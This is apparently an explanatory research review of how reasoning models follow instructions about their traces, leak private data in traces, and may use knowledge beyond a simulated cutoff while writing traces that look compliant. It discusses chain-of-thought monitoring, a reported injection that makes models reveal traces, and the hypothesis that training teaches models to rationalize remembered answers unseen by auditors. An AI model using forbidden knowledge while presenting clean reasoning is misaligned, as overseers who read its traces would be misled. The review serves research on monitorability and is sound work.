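All of these tests scored the final response. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models also follow instructions about their reasoning. It paired each of 300 questions in maths, science and common sense with one of six instructions. The reasoning had to be in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, use JSON, use only capital letters or avoid commas.

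The study tested six open models with 14 billion to 671 billion parameters, and left out Claude and OpenAI's o-series because their APIs did not return the reasoning traces. On average, the models followed the instruction in 15.6% of traces. When the same instruction applied to the response, they followed it 57.3% of the time. The best model, Qwen3-235B, followed it 25.0% of the time in the trace and 78.7% in the response.

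The results depended heavily on the instruction. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, and every model did so at least 27% of the time. No model produced a trace in JSON or in capital letters, although GPT-OSS-120B used JSON correctly in 75% of its responses.

The word limit was harder for some models to meet than for others. Kwon and colleagues set it so that a model ignoring the instruction would still meet it about 20% of the time. According to their appendix, though, they took the limits in the published dataset from GPT-OSS-120B, which usually wrote the shortest traces. A model that normally writes longer traces would meet those limits less often.

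Kwon and colleagues scored the trace and the response in separate runs with different prompts. To score the response, they had the model write out its reasoning again where the user could see it, and checked whether that text followed the instruction. The scores therefore show that models are worse at controlling their traces than their responses, but not how often a model follows the instruction in only one of the two within a single run.

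When Kwon and colleagues told models that their trace had broken the instruction and had them try again, average compliance rose by 16.6 points, but no model reached 45%. Some of the gain came from shorter traces on the second try, which made the word limit easier to meet. Training GPT-OSS-20B on corrected traces raised its compliance from 11% to 27%, but its accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. With longer training, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%.

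### Private data in traces

Research on privacy shows the mismatch within single outputs, for a rule about information rather than style. A model working as a personal assistant may have access to a user's age, address and medical history, and must decide what to share. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models invented user profiles with 26 such details and a task such as booking a restaurant table, then asked for one of the details. A doctor's office has good reason to ask for the user's age, but a restaurant usually doesn't.

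The prompt told the models to replace sensitive details with placeholders in their reasoning. Seven of the eight reasoning models used placeholders in about 1% of their traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 used them in 5%. Depending on the model, private data appeared in 19% to 78% of traces, and the share was about half for six of the eight.

Green and colleagues attribute most of these leaks to simple recall. A model asked for the user's age tends to write it down while considering whether to share it. The model that answered the question about El Salvador and Bitcoin did something similar when it mentioned a vote held after its cutoff and then gave the permitted answer.

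More reasoning widened the mismatch between answers and traces. Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175. The share of answers that protected private details rose by about 10 percentage points on average, while the share of traces containing private data rose by about 12. Two of the models also became less useful because they withheld more of the details they should have shared, so part of the improvement in privacy may have been general caution.

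Private data in a trace can still reach other people. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly refused to give the user's age, then started reasoning again inside its answer and wrote that the user was 41. Green and colleagues also showed that an attacker can get a model to reveal its trace by planting a simple instruction in text the model reads.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found the same pattern in newer models when it tested how they handle confidential records about other people. In four families of reasoning models, 3% to 49% of replies revealed protected information only in the trace. Qwen3 8B leaked records in 55% of its answers with reasoning off and 42% with it on, but with reasoning on, 65% of its replies leaked a record in the answer or the trace. Telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference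 for any of them. In some traces, models translated German, French or Italian records into English, so a simple search for the original wording could miss the leak.

Reasoning does not always make answers more private. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) reran four models on the same 1,000 tasks, changing only whether they reasoned. Reasoning lowered the leak rate in final responses from 89.4% to 81.4%. In conversations between two models, *Loose Lips* (2026) found that Qwen models trained to reason generally gave away more private information than versions that don't reason. But at the smallest size, 4 billion parameters, both versions were among the worst leakers in the test.

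### Training the trace and the answer separately

Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, treated private data in traces as a failure to follow instructions. They trained six small open models to follow rules about their reasoning, using examples with no private data. An example might ask for reasoning as a list of bullet points, or in the voice of Jack Sparrow. They then scored the trace and the answer separately on IFEval. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

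| Version of Qwen3-8B | Rules obeyed in the trace | Rules obeyed in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.3% | 87.0% |
| Version best at obeying in the trace | 76.3% | 47.5% |
| Separate training for trace and answer | 76.3% | 86.2% |

Before training, the model must have obeyed at least 48% of the rules in its answer but not in its trace, because its two scores differed by that much. In the version trained to obey in the trace, the trace score was higher, and the model must have obeyed at least 29% of the rules in its trace but not in its answer. Anyone who judged that version's answers by reading its traces would have badly overestimated how well the answers followed instructions.

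Puerto and colleagues got the results in the last row by using one small set of additional weights while the model reasoned and swapping in another when it began its answer. The combination also reduced leaks of private data, raising the average privacy score on two tests by about 22 percentage points, and by 52 points in the best case. Some models became less useful as a result. All six models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the method may work differently on larger ones.

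### Control over reasoning in newer models

Puerto and colleagues want models to have more control over their traces, but OpenAI sees a safety benefit in models having little control, because a model that can't change its reasoning on request may also be unable to hide misconduct from someone who reads it. The safety report OpenAI published with GPT-5.5 in April 2026 describes a test of more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words related to the problem, writing only in lowercase or adding a given word to every sentence.

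GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 0.2% of traces that were 50,000 characters long, compared with 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 0.5% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI notes that longer traces are harder to control, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 15.6% that Kwon and colleagues found. In a trace that long, a model could try to write entirely in lowercase and still fail because of a few capital letters.

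Even so, the newer models had trouble following instructions about their traces. It is harder to tell whether reasoning still makes models worse at following instructions in their answers. The drops in 2025 were already small for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and they may be even smaller for newer models, but the 2026 results mostly concern traces and privacy. Researchers also can't repeat Li and colleagues' comparison on models whose reasoning is always on.

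Of these rules, OpenAI's instruction to avoid certain words is the closest to a simulated cutoff, which also puts some subjects off limits. Models rarely obey such instructions in long traces, but models told to respect a cutoff usually keep later events out of their traces, even when their forecasts suggest that they used them.

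## Can reasoning look compliant while the answer still uses forbidden knowledge?

*Simulated Ignorance Fails*, posted in January 2026, provides the main evidence that reasoning can look compliant while the answer draws on later knowledge. Li and colleagues told nine models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, then had GPT-4o search the reasoning traces for references to anything later. GPT-4o flagged fewer than 2% of the traces, but the models still scored clearly better on questions about events in their training data than on questions about events after it ended.

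That difference points to unstated knowledge only if GPT-4o caught most of the violations and the two groups of questions were about equally hard.

### Seen and unseen questions

The questions came from tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus between 2023 and 2025. They had yes-or-no answers and covered six areas, including business, technology and geopolitics.

Of the nine models they studied, Li and colleagues counted GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 as reasoning models. The other six were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. All nine came out in 2024 or 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

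The models' stated knowledge cutoffs ran from April 2024 to January 2025. One set of 201 questions resolved before the earliest cutoff, so every model had probably seen the outcomes in training. A second set of 276 resolved after the latest cutoff, so no model should have seen the outcomes. The paper gives the total as both 477 and 470, but the two sets add up to 477.

Li and colleagues asked each model to answer the questions directly and with step-by-step reasoning, in each case with and without the cutoff instruction. They ran each of these four prompts three times per question and averaged the three forecasts.

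On the seen questions, the instruction asks a model to act as if it didn't know the outcome. On the unseen questions, it really doesn't know. If the instruction worked perfectly, Li and colleagues argue, a model would forecast both sets about equally well. They therefore measured the gap between its average Brier scores:

Δ = mean *B* (unseen questions) − mean *B* (seen questions)

Lower Brier scores are better, so a positive gap means that the model did better on the events it had seen.

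### What the instruction and the reasoning changed

The instruction made forecasts on the seen questions worse, as intended, and closed 48% of the gap. The abstract describes the rest as "a 52% performance gap", which means that 52% of the original difference remained, not that scores differed by 52%.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions, leaving a difference of 0.010, but only 33% of the gap on politics and geopolitics questions, leaving 0.111. Li and colleagues suggest that events such as elections are harder for models to suppress because so much training text covers them.

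Without the instruction, asking for step-by-step reasoning made forecasts worse on the seen questions and better on the unseen ones. Li and colleagues think a model that has to give only a number can recall the outcome directly, and that writing out an argument disrupts this shortcut. With the instruction in place, reasoning changed little:

| | Six non-reasoning models | Three reasoning models |
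|---|---|---|
| Gap with the instruction, direct answer | 0.064 | 0.086 |
| Gap with the instruction and step-by-step reasoning | 0.067 | 0.097 |
| Clean traces, seen questions | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Logically consistent traces, seen questions | 96.7% | 99.4% |

Reasoning narrowed the gap, as Li and colleagues write, but only for prompts without the instruction. With the instruction, the gap grew slightly in both groups, by 0.003 and 0.011. Changes that small could easily be noise with about 200 seen questions, so the safest reading is that reasoning didn't help.

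The instruction reduced the number of references to later events in the traces. A researcher who compared traces written with and without it might have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

### How much the flagged traces can explain

The flagged traces are too few to account for the gap, even if each one contained a leaked outcome that improved the forecast as much as possible. Brier scores run from 0 to 1, so a leak can improve the score on a question by at most 1. If 1.8% of forecasts improved by that much, the average would improve by 0.018, but the gap for the same models was 0.067.

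The limit is somewhat higher because Li and colleagues averaged three forecasts for each question. A single flagged trace can move that average by at most 1/3. The score improves most if the error starts at its maximum of 1 and falls to 2/3:

1² − (2/3)² = 5/9

In the worst case, every flagged trace belongs to a different question. If *f* is the share of traces that GPT-4o flagged, they can then affect up to 3*f* of the questions, and the average score improves by at most

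3*f* × 5/9 = 5*f*/3

For the non-reasoning models, *f* is 0.018 and the limit is 0.03, which leaves a gap of at least 0.037. For the reasoning models, *f* is 0.012 and the limit is 0.02, which leaves a gap of at least 0.077.

The flagged traces probably explain much less than this. The limit assumes that, without leaks, all three forecasts would have given the wrong outcome a probability of 100%. Human forecasters scored about 0.23 on the seen questions. If a model scored the same without leaks, and leaks then made 1.8% of its scores perfect, its average would improve by only about 0.004.

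The rest of the gap may have arisen because the models used later knowledge without mentioning it, because GPT-4o missed violations, or because the unseen questions were harder for reasons unrelated to leakage.

### Whether the unseen questions were harder

Li and colleagues compared the two sets using forecasts by the Metaculus community. They used only forecasts from the first two weeks after each question opened, so that people could not benefit from late news. The human forecasters scored 0.232 on the seen questions and 0.243 on the unseen ones, a difference of just 0.011.

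Li and colleagues report that the models scored 0.11 on average under simulated ignorance and 0.24 under true ignorance, a difference of 0.13. But 0.11 appears to be the score without the cutoff instruction, and an illustration at the start of the paper labels it that way. The gaps in the table above also average only about 0.07 across the nine models, so if the models scored 0.24 on the unseen questions, they should have scored about 0.17 on the seen ones with the instruction. The human comparison therefore makes the remaining gap look almost twice as large as it was. The human difference of 0.011 is still much smaller than 0.07.

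The unseen questions also required forecasting further ahead than the seen ones, and the comparison doesn't test the effect of this difference. The simulated cutoff was always 1 January 2023. The seen questions resolved within about 15 months of that date, and the unseen ones more than two years after it. Even a model that used no knowledge from after the cutoff might therefore have done worse on the unseen questions. The human forecasters didn't face this problem, because they could read current news when each question opened.

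Models probably didn't obey perfectly on the unseen questions either. Using what they knew of 2023 and 2024 would have improved their forecasts of 2025 events and narrowed the gap. It is hard to tell which effect was larger.

A better check compares two models on the same questions. Li and colleagues used questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's stated cutoff of September 2024 but before the January 2025 cutoff they give for DeepSeek-V3.2. Lower scores are better, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 while GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On the unseen questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, scoring 0.23 to its 0.21, so DeepSeek-V3.2 had an advantage only where its training data covered the outcomes.

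Both models answered the same questions, so neither difficulty nor distance from the simulated cutoff can explain the result. But these questions are not in the two main sets, and Li and colleagues don't report how many there were. They also give DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff as December 2024 in another table. If that date is right, its training data may not include some of the outcomes, and the comparison would understate the model's advantage.

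Li and colleagues also plotted scores by quarter for the same two models. GPT-5.1's score worsened by about 0.13 at its cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's worsened by about 0.17 at its own cutoff a few months later. If harder questions alone explained these drops, both models' scores should have worsened at the same time.

The size of these jumps is less certain. A rise of 0.17 from 0.136 would put DeepSeek-V3.2 at about 0.31 in early 2025, well above its average of 0.23 on unseen questions, so that quarter may have been unusually hard. The plots also cover only two of the nine models.

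### Recent background or remembered outcomes

Zhang and Stadie came closest to a reply in August 2026, although they don't discuss the study. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff, so no model could have memorized an outcome. They then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 on a Brier scale adjusted for how well a crowd of human forecasters did.

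They attribute this to recency. Models know more about the period just before their training data ended, and that background becomes less useful for later events. Their largest difference is close to the 0.064 that Li and colleagues found in non-reasoning models, although the two studies scored forecasts differently. So a gap of that size could arise even if a model had memorized no outcomes.

Recent background can be a legitimate advantage in an ordinary backtest, but not here, because the prompt ruled out everything after 1 January 2023. A model that forecast an event in December 2023 from its memory of that autumn's news would have broken the instruction even if it didn't remember the result. The same applies to DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data included more news from late 2024 than GPT-5.1's did. The possibility that the models used recent background makes it less certain that they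 recalled outcomes, but it doesn't show that they kept to the cutoff.

The jumps at each model's cutoff are better evidence that the models remembered outcomes, since background knowledge should fade gradually. Zhang and Stadie looked for such jumps in four leading models, using other models as controls, and found no significant jump at any model's own cutoff. Their test could reliably detect only jumps larger than 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model and date. A separate comparison within one model family found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5. These estimates are all smaller than the jumps Li and colleagues report.

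### How far the audit can be trusted

The audit checked traces for logical errors and cutoff violations. A trace failed on logic if it contradicted itself, contained a mathematical error or reached a conclusion that didn't match its argument. It failed on the cutoff if it referred to information that nobody could have had on the cutoff date.

To validate the audit, Li and colleagues had people annotate 36 traces. The annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 34 of the traces (94%) for both checks. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.64 for the logic check and 0.86 for the cutoff check. Li and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap comes from implicit knowledge rather than failures of the audit.

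A sample of 36 traces is too small to support that conclusion on its own. The 94% agreement and kappa of 0.86 imply that GPT-4o flagged about 10 of the traces and called about 26 clean. Any violations it missed would be among those 26. Even if people had found none there, the true share of violations among traces it called clean could have been as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence.

If 11% of the traces contained violations that GPT-4o had missed, and each had the largest possible effect, they could explain the whole gap. More realistic effects would explain far less. If a model averaged 0.23 without leaks, and leaks made 11% of its scores perfect, its average would improve by about 0.025. Missed violations could account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

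*OracleProto* (2026) reports a much larger check of its framework, which tests forecasters with search results from before a cutoff. In a random sample of 10,000 results that had passed the framework's filter, a model labelled 137 as leaking later facts. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the results that the model had labelled clean. The researchers say this doesn't prove that the miss rate is zero. The same calculation as above puts it below about 0.3%.

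Automated auditors can also raise false alarms. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a web page about typical June weather that one model flagged as a leak because June 2025 came after the cutoff. A second model correctly classified it as general climate information. The researchers also scanned their forecasters' reasoning traces for later events, which is the kind of check that Li and colleagues warn against relying on. But they had other protection because their models' stated cutoffs came before the forecast dates.

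For some models, the audit probably didn't cover all of the reasoning. OpenAI doesn't return the raw reasoning of models such as GPT-5.1 through its API, so GPT-4o could only have read the explanation that the prompt asked for. The private reasoning could therefore have contained an explicit violation that didn't appear in the text GPT-4o checked.

### The paired examples

Li and colleagues illustrate their finding with two pairs of forecasts. In each pair, one question was supposed to be seen and the other unseen. The models were told to reason and to respect the 2023 cutoff.

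One seen question was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by 1 January 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro's trace described a lasting ceasefire within a year as relatively rare and gave a starting estimate of 10% to 20%. The model's final answer was 4%, and there was no ceasefire. Li and colleagues think the argument in the trace probably rationalized an outcome the model already knew.

That may be so, but a cautious forecaster in January 2023 could have reached the same number without knowing the outcome. The choice of number also made little difference to the score. A forecast of 0.15, the middle of the model's own range, would have scored 0.0225 instead of 0.0016. We can't tell from one answer like this whether the model remembered the outcome.

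The matching question was whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a probability of 0.45. It cited a report from 25 November 2024 that a 60-day deal was close, estimated a 70% chance of a deal and a 60% chance that it would hold, and multiplied them to get 0.42. Li and colleagues present this as an example of honest uncertainty without knowledge of the outcome.

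The ceasefire took effect on 27 November 2024, according to International IDEA's *60-day ceasefire reached between Lebanon and Israel* (2024). That was two days after the report in the trace and before the model's stated cutoff of January 2025, so the outcome may well have been in its training data. The question also resolved too early to qualify for the study's set of unseen questions. The main text attributes the forecast to DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the study lists the same cutoff for both.

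The trace given as an example of honest forecasting also appears to violate the cutoff explicitly. It cites a report from November 2024, which a model limited to knowledge from before 2023 shouldn't do unless the question supplied the report. The supposed rationalization contains no explicit violation.

In the second pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. It gave a probability of 1.00, which was correct, and wrote that the parliaments of Turkey and Hungary had ratified the accession. Hungary's parliament approved Finland's application in March 2023, and Finland joined on 4 April. The trace is clearly an explicit violation. Li and colleagues describe it as recall of information that should have been unavailable, yet they include it among cases meant to show knowledge that an audit can't catch. They don't mention whether GPT-4o flagged it.

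Only the last question fits its label. It asked whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for space exploration, in June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash assumed about one signing a month and used the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting random events, to calculate the chance of at least one:

1 − *e*⁻¹ ≈ 0.63

It answered 0.67, and no country signed. The calculation is a reasonable way to forecast without knowing the outcome.

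The study is best known for reporting implicit leakage, in which the reasoning trace looks compliant but the answer uses forbidden knowledge. None of its four examples clearly shows this, and the evidence for it comes from the average scores.

### Do reasoning models hide leaks better?

The reasoning models had slightly cleaner traces than the others, and larger gaps. Li and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning caused both. Training rewards a model for following instructions and for getting the right answer, and these goals conflict when the model has learned an outcome it isn't supposed to use. They suggest that the model learns to write reasoning that avoids obvious violations but still leads to the remembered answer.

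The study can't establish this, because Li and colleagues didn't train any models or compare versions of one model before and after such training. The reasoning group had only three models, and the other group included gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which are also reasoning models, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate reasoning models from the rest. The share of clean traces also barely differed between the groups, at 98.8% and 98.2%.

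Reasoning models might have larger gaps simply because they had learned more about the events from training. Their cutoffs were September 2024 or later, at least five months after the last seen question resolved, so articles about the outcomes had more time to enter their training data. In the non-reasoning group, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's data ended in April 2024. That group also included smaller models such as gpt-oss-20b, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* notes that larger models tend to memorize more facts, which raises the risk of leakage.

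The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on what it rewards. *TEMPO* (2026) used it to train models to select evidence from before a given cutoff. On predictions about stock rankings, salaries and legal outcomes, leakage fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. This is evidence that reinforcement learning need not make models worse at keeping to a cutoff. But a model could also reduce the leakage visible in its reasoning by hiding it better, so to rule out rationalization, researchers would have to show that the models' answers no longer benefited from later knowledge.

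### Related results

No one appears to have directly repeated the study as of October 2026. Li and colleagues advise researchers to test forecasting only on events after every model's cutoff, and to trust performance more than clean traces when checking for leakage. Some work on other tasks supports this advice.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested whether models had memorized economic and financial data. The models recalled exact values from before their knowledge cutoff, but the researchers found no recall of later data. When told to respect a historical boundary, the models still answered as accurately as if they had recalled the figures. Hiding names and dates didn't solve the problem either, because the models could work them out from very little context.

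*WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, also compares accuracy before and after each model's cutoff. When models got only the question and couldn't search for evidence, their accuracy dropped after the cutoff. The researchers warn that including earlier questions can make recent models look much better at forecasting than they are. The drop supports the advice to use later questions, but it could partly reflect recency.

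The closest parallel comes from a study of simulated survey respondents. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a model playing a person who has never heard of a product can rate it without using what the model knows about it. The study paired obscure real items with invented ones that had similar names. For example, it paired psyllium husk, a dietary supplement, with the made-up "Psyllyer humb". If the model ignored what it knew, it should have rated the two about the same.

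Lee and colleagues asked each of two models 96 questions about 24 real items, with prompts stating that the person had never heard of the item. Neither model claimed to know any of them. But under the same instruction, five models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families rated real items with favourable facts 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41). Every model showed the effect, from 0.19 points in GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.41 in Gemini 3.5 Flash.

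For real items with unfavourable facts, the average difference was close to zero, at 0.08 points. It concealed two opposite effects. Models rated hazardous household chemicals 0.57 points lower than their twins, but rated brands with unfavourable records 0.63 points higher. Simply recognizing a name may raise its rating, while knowledge of its faults may lower it. Lee and colleagues separate the two by assuming that recognition affects good and bad items equally, and that the facts push their ratings in opposite directions by equal amounts. If *d*₊ and *d*₋ are the differences for favourable and unfavourable items, then

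recognition = (*d*₊ + *d*₋)/2

facts = (*d*₊ − *d*₋)/2

For household chemicals, where *d*₊ is 0.285 and *d*₋ is −0.565, this gives an effect of −0.14 for recognition and 0.425 for facts. A negative effect of recognition is odd and may mean the assumptions don't hold exactly. But a model that knew nothing about the chemicals would have had little reason to rate the hazardous ones so far below their twins.

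This design avoids the main weakness of Li and colleagues' comparison, which depended on events from two different periods being equally hard to forecast. Here, each real item has its own baseline from the same model under the same prompt. The result does depend on how well the invented names match the real ones, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the match was imperfect and that an invented name can itself suggest something good or bad. They also had no ratings from people who really hadn't heard of the items. The study shows that what a model reports about its knowledge can differ from how it behaves. But the denials were answers to a direct question rather than reasoning traces, so the study didn't test whether a written argument would have revealed the difference.

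## How can an answer depend on knowledge that the reasoning never mentions?

A language model uses the same weights to write its reasoning and its answer, and a simulated cutoff doesn't remove any knowledge from them. What the model learned about the outcome can therefore affect which arguments it writes down and which answer it then gives, even if every fact in the text dates from before the cutoff.

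### Where the outcome can enter

A model picks each token using probabilities it computes from the prompt, the text so far and its weights. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains how this can distort forecasts. Training text includes accounts written after an event, so a model may learn both that a company announced a loan and that its share price then jumped. That association can make an optimistic word more likely even if the model never mentions the jump.

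A model could write many different traces in response to one prompt. If *x* is the prompt, *r* a complete trace and *a* an answer, the probability of the answer is a sum over all the traces the model might write:

*P*(*a* | *x*) = Σ *P*(*r* | *x*) × *P*(*a* | *x*, *r*), summed over every trace *r*

*P*(*r* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes trace *r* given *x*, and *P*(*a* | *x*, *r*) is the probability that it then gives answer *a*. Both depend on the model's weights, so knowledge of the outcome can affect which trace the model writes, which answer it gives after that trace, or both.

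An auditor usually sees one trace and one answer. She can't tell from these how likely the model was to write that trace, or what it would have answered after the same trace if it had never learned the outcome.

### One forecast, three routes

In an invented example, Halden Foods agrees in November 2022 to buy a rival, and a regulator has to approve the merger. A user tells a model to use nothing from after 1 January 2023 and asks how likely the merger is to go through by the end of 2023. It did go through, and the model's training text included the news.

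The memory could affect which precedents the model cites. Suppose a copy of the model that never saw the news would write one of two traces. Half the time, it would cite past mergers that regulators approved and forecast 0.7. The other half, it would cite mergers that regulators blocked and forecast 0.3. Its average forecast would be 0.5. If the memory makes the model cite the approved mergers 90% of the time, the average becomes

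0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

and the average Brier score improves from 0.29 to 0.13. In each trace, the precedents are real, they predate the cutoff, and the number follows from them. Only someone who collected many traces could notice that the model rarely mentions the blocked mergers.

The memory could also affect the final number without changing the trace. Suppose the model cites both kinds of merger and concludes that the chance is between 40% and 70%. Without the memory it would answer 55%, and with it the model answers 70%. Both answers are within the range, so the reasoning supports either one. A careful reader could notice that an answer of 90% falls outside the range.

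Staying within the range still brings much of the benefit of cheating. Zhang and Stadie model a leaked forecast as a blend of the honest forecast *h* and the outcome *y*:

*p* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wy*

The weight *w* is 0 if nothing leaks and 1 if the model reports the outcome. The leak reduces the honest forecast's Brier score by a fraction *w*(2 − *w*). A forecast that moves from 0.55 to 0.70 covers a third of the distance to 1, so *w* is 1/3 and the reduction is 5/9, or about 56%.

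The model might remember a spring 2023 report that the regulator had dropped its objections, but not the outcome. Zhang and Stadie call this evidence leakage.

Finally, the memory could make the model more confident in a conclusion it would have reached anyway. The model might leave out two reasons for doubt that it would otherwise have listed, and put the probability of approval at 0.95 instead of 0.7. To a reader, this looks like the ordinary overconfidence that models often show on questions whose outcomes they don't know. The two can be told apart only over many questions, because an overconfident model without the memory would also answer 0.95 for mergers that fell through.

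### Influence through the choice of sentences

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether information can influence an answer through a trace that never mentions it. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a small open reasoning model, multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer. They picked 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each one, a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of that trace into a prompt without the hint, had the model finish the reasoning 100 times, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on.

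The more sentences Macar and colleagues copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. The prompt no longer contained the hint, so its influence must have come through the copied sentences. The selection of traces exaggerates this effect, since any trace that ends in a given answer will push a model towards that answer if most of the trace is copied into the prompt, whether or not a hint shaped it. But the researchers also found that "Wait", a word these models often use when they start to reconsider, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

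Their second experiment estimated how much of an influence passed through the reasoning text. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job, based on résumés that differed only in the candidate's name. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in their reasoning about such decisions. On average, differences in the kinds of sentences in the traces accounted for 77.5% of the gap in interview decisions between Black women and White men. The regression behind this estimate was significant for five of the eight résumés, so the result is only suggestive. The remaining gap could reflect a direct effect of the name on the decision, or differences in wording that the analysis didn't capture.

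An experimenter can delete a hint or a name from the prompt, but the memory of an outcome is stored in the model's weights, so the same tests are much harder to run on a knowledge cutoff.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, changed the model's internal state instead. They studied five small models that were not trained to reason, on yes-or-no tasks such as judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity just before it began reasoning. The probe's AUC, a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped the models most.

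Cox and colleagues then pushed the models' internal activity towards the wrong answer as the models wrote. This often changed the answer, and the reasoning went wrong in two main ways. Sometimes the trace itself changed, and the model invented a premise to fit the wrong answer, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. At other times the change was in the step from trace to answer, and the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

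An auditor could catch both of these failures, because one leaves a false statement and the other leaves a gap in the logic. A remembered outcome is harder to catch because it is true, and there are often true precedents that point towards it. The experiment has two limits. The push continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may have affected the answer directly. The same method also had little effect on the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tried.

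### Answers that form before the reasoning reaches them

Larger reasoning models can also settle on an answer well before their text reveals it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. At many points in each trace, they compared three ways of predicting the model's final answer. A probe predicted the answer from the model's internal activity. Forced answering cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text so far and identified which answer the model had settled on, if any.

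On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up later. On the harder questions, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and the monitor changed over the trace, with 0 meaning that they changed at the same rate:

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
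|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

For 215 of 522 recall questions, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's final answer stayed at or above 90% from beginning to end. One question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

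Not all of the reasoning was like this. Backtracking and sudden realizations were about twice as common per step in the traces where the probe was less confident. On a question about Python, the reasoning first supported the answer for Python 2, then changed course because the question was about Python 3. The probe's prediction changed at about the same point.

A probe may predict a model's answer by picking up the word the model is about to write, so a correct prediction doesn't prove that the model has settled on that answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) show this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and probed it just before it named a wrong candidate. The probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% by chance. A second probe identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance.

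The result reversed in a setting closer to that of Boppana and colleagues. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions, a probe could read the final answer much more easily than the next candidate. Han and colleagues can't tell which change caused the reversal, because they changed the model, the task and the probe together.

Results on other tasks also vary. In *Why2Speak* (2026), for the first three quarters of the reasoning, a probe for a model's decision did barely better than a classifier that read only the text, but it reached 0.976 by the end. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that the answer a model would give if stopped usually became correct and stayed correct only near the end of a calculation. The paper recommends checking whether an early answer persists and whether changing the model's internal activity changes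 the answer.

Forced answering partly meets these objections for the recall questions, because the model gave its eventual answer when its reasoning was cut off early. Backtest questions whose outcomes a model has memorized are more like recall questions than like hard science problems. If the comparison holds, a model would tend to settle on an answer early in exactly those forecasts where it is supposed to have no knowledge of the outcome, and then write an argument as if the outcome were still uncertain. Boppana and colleagues didn't test this, since they let their models use all their knowledge.

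### Internal features tied to the date

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, examined models' internal activity for the difference between respecting a date and using hindsight. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent this activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as mentions of years. Researchers can strengthen a feature while the model writes to see what changes.

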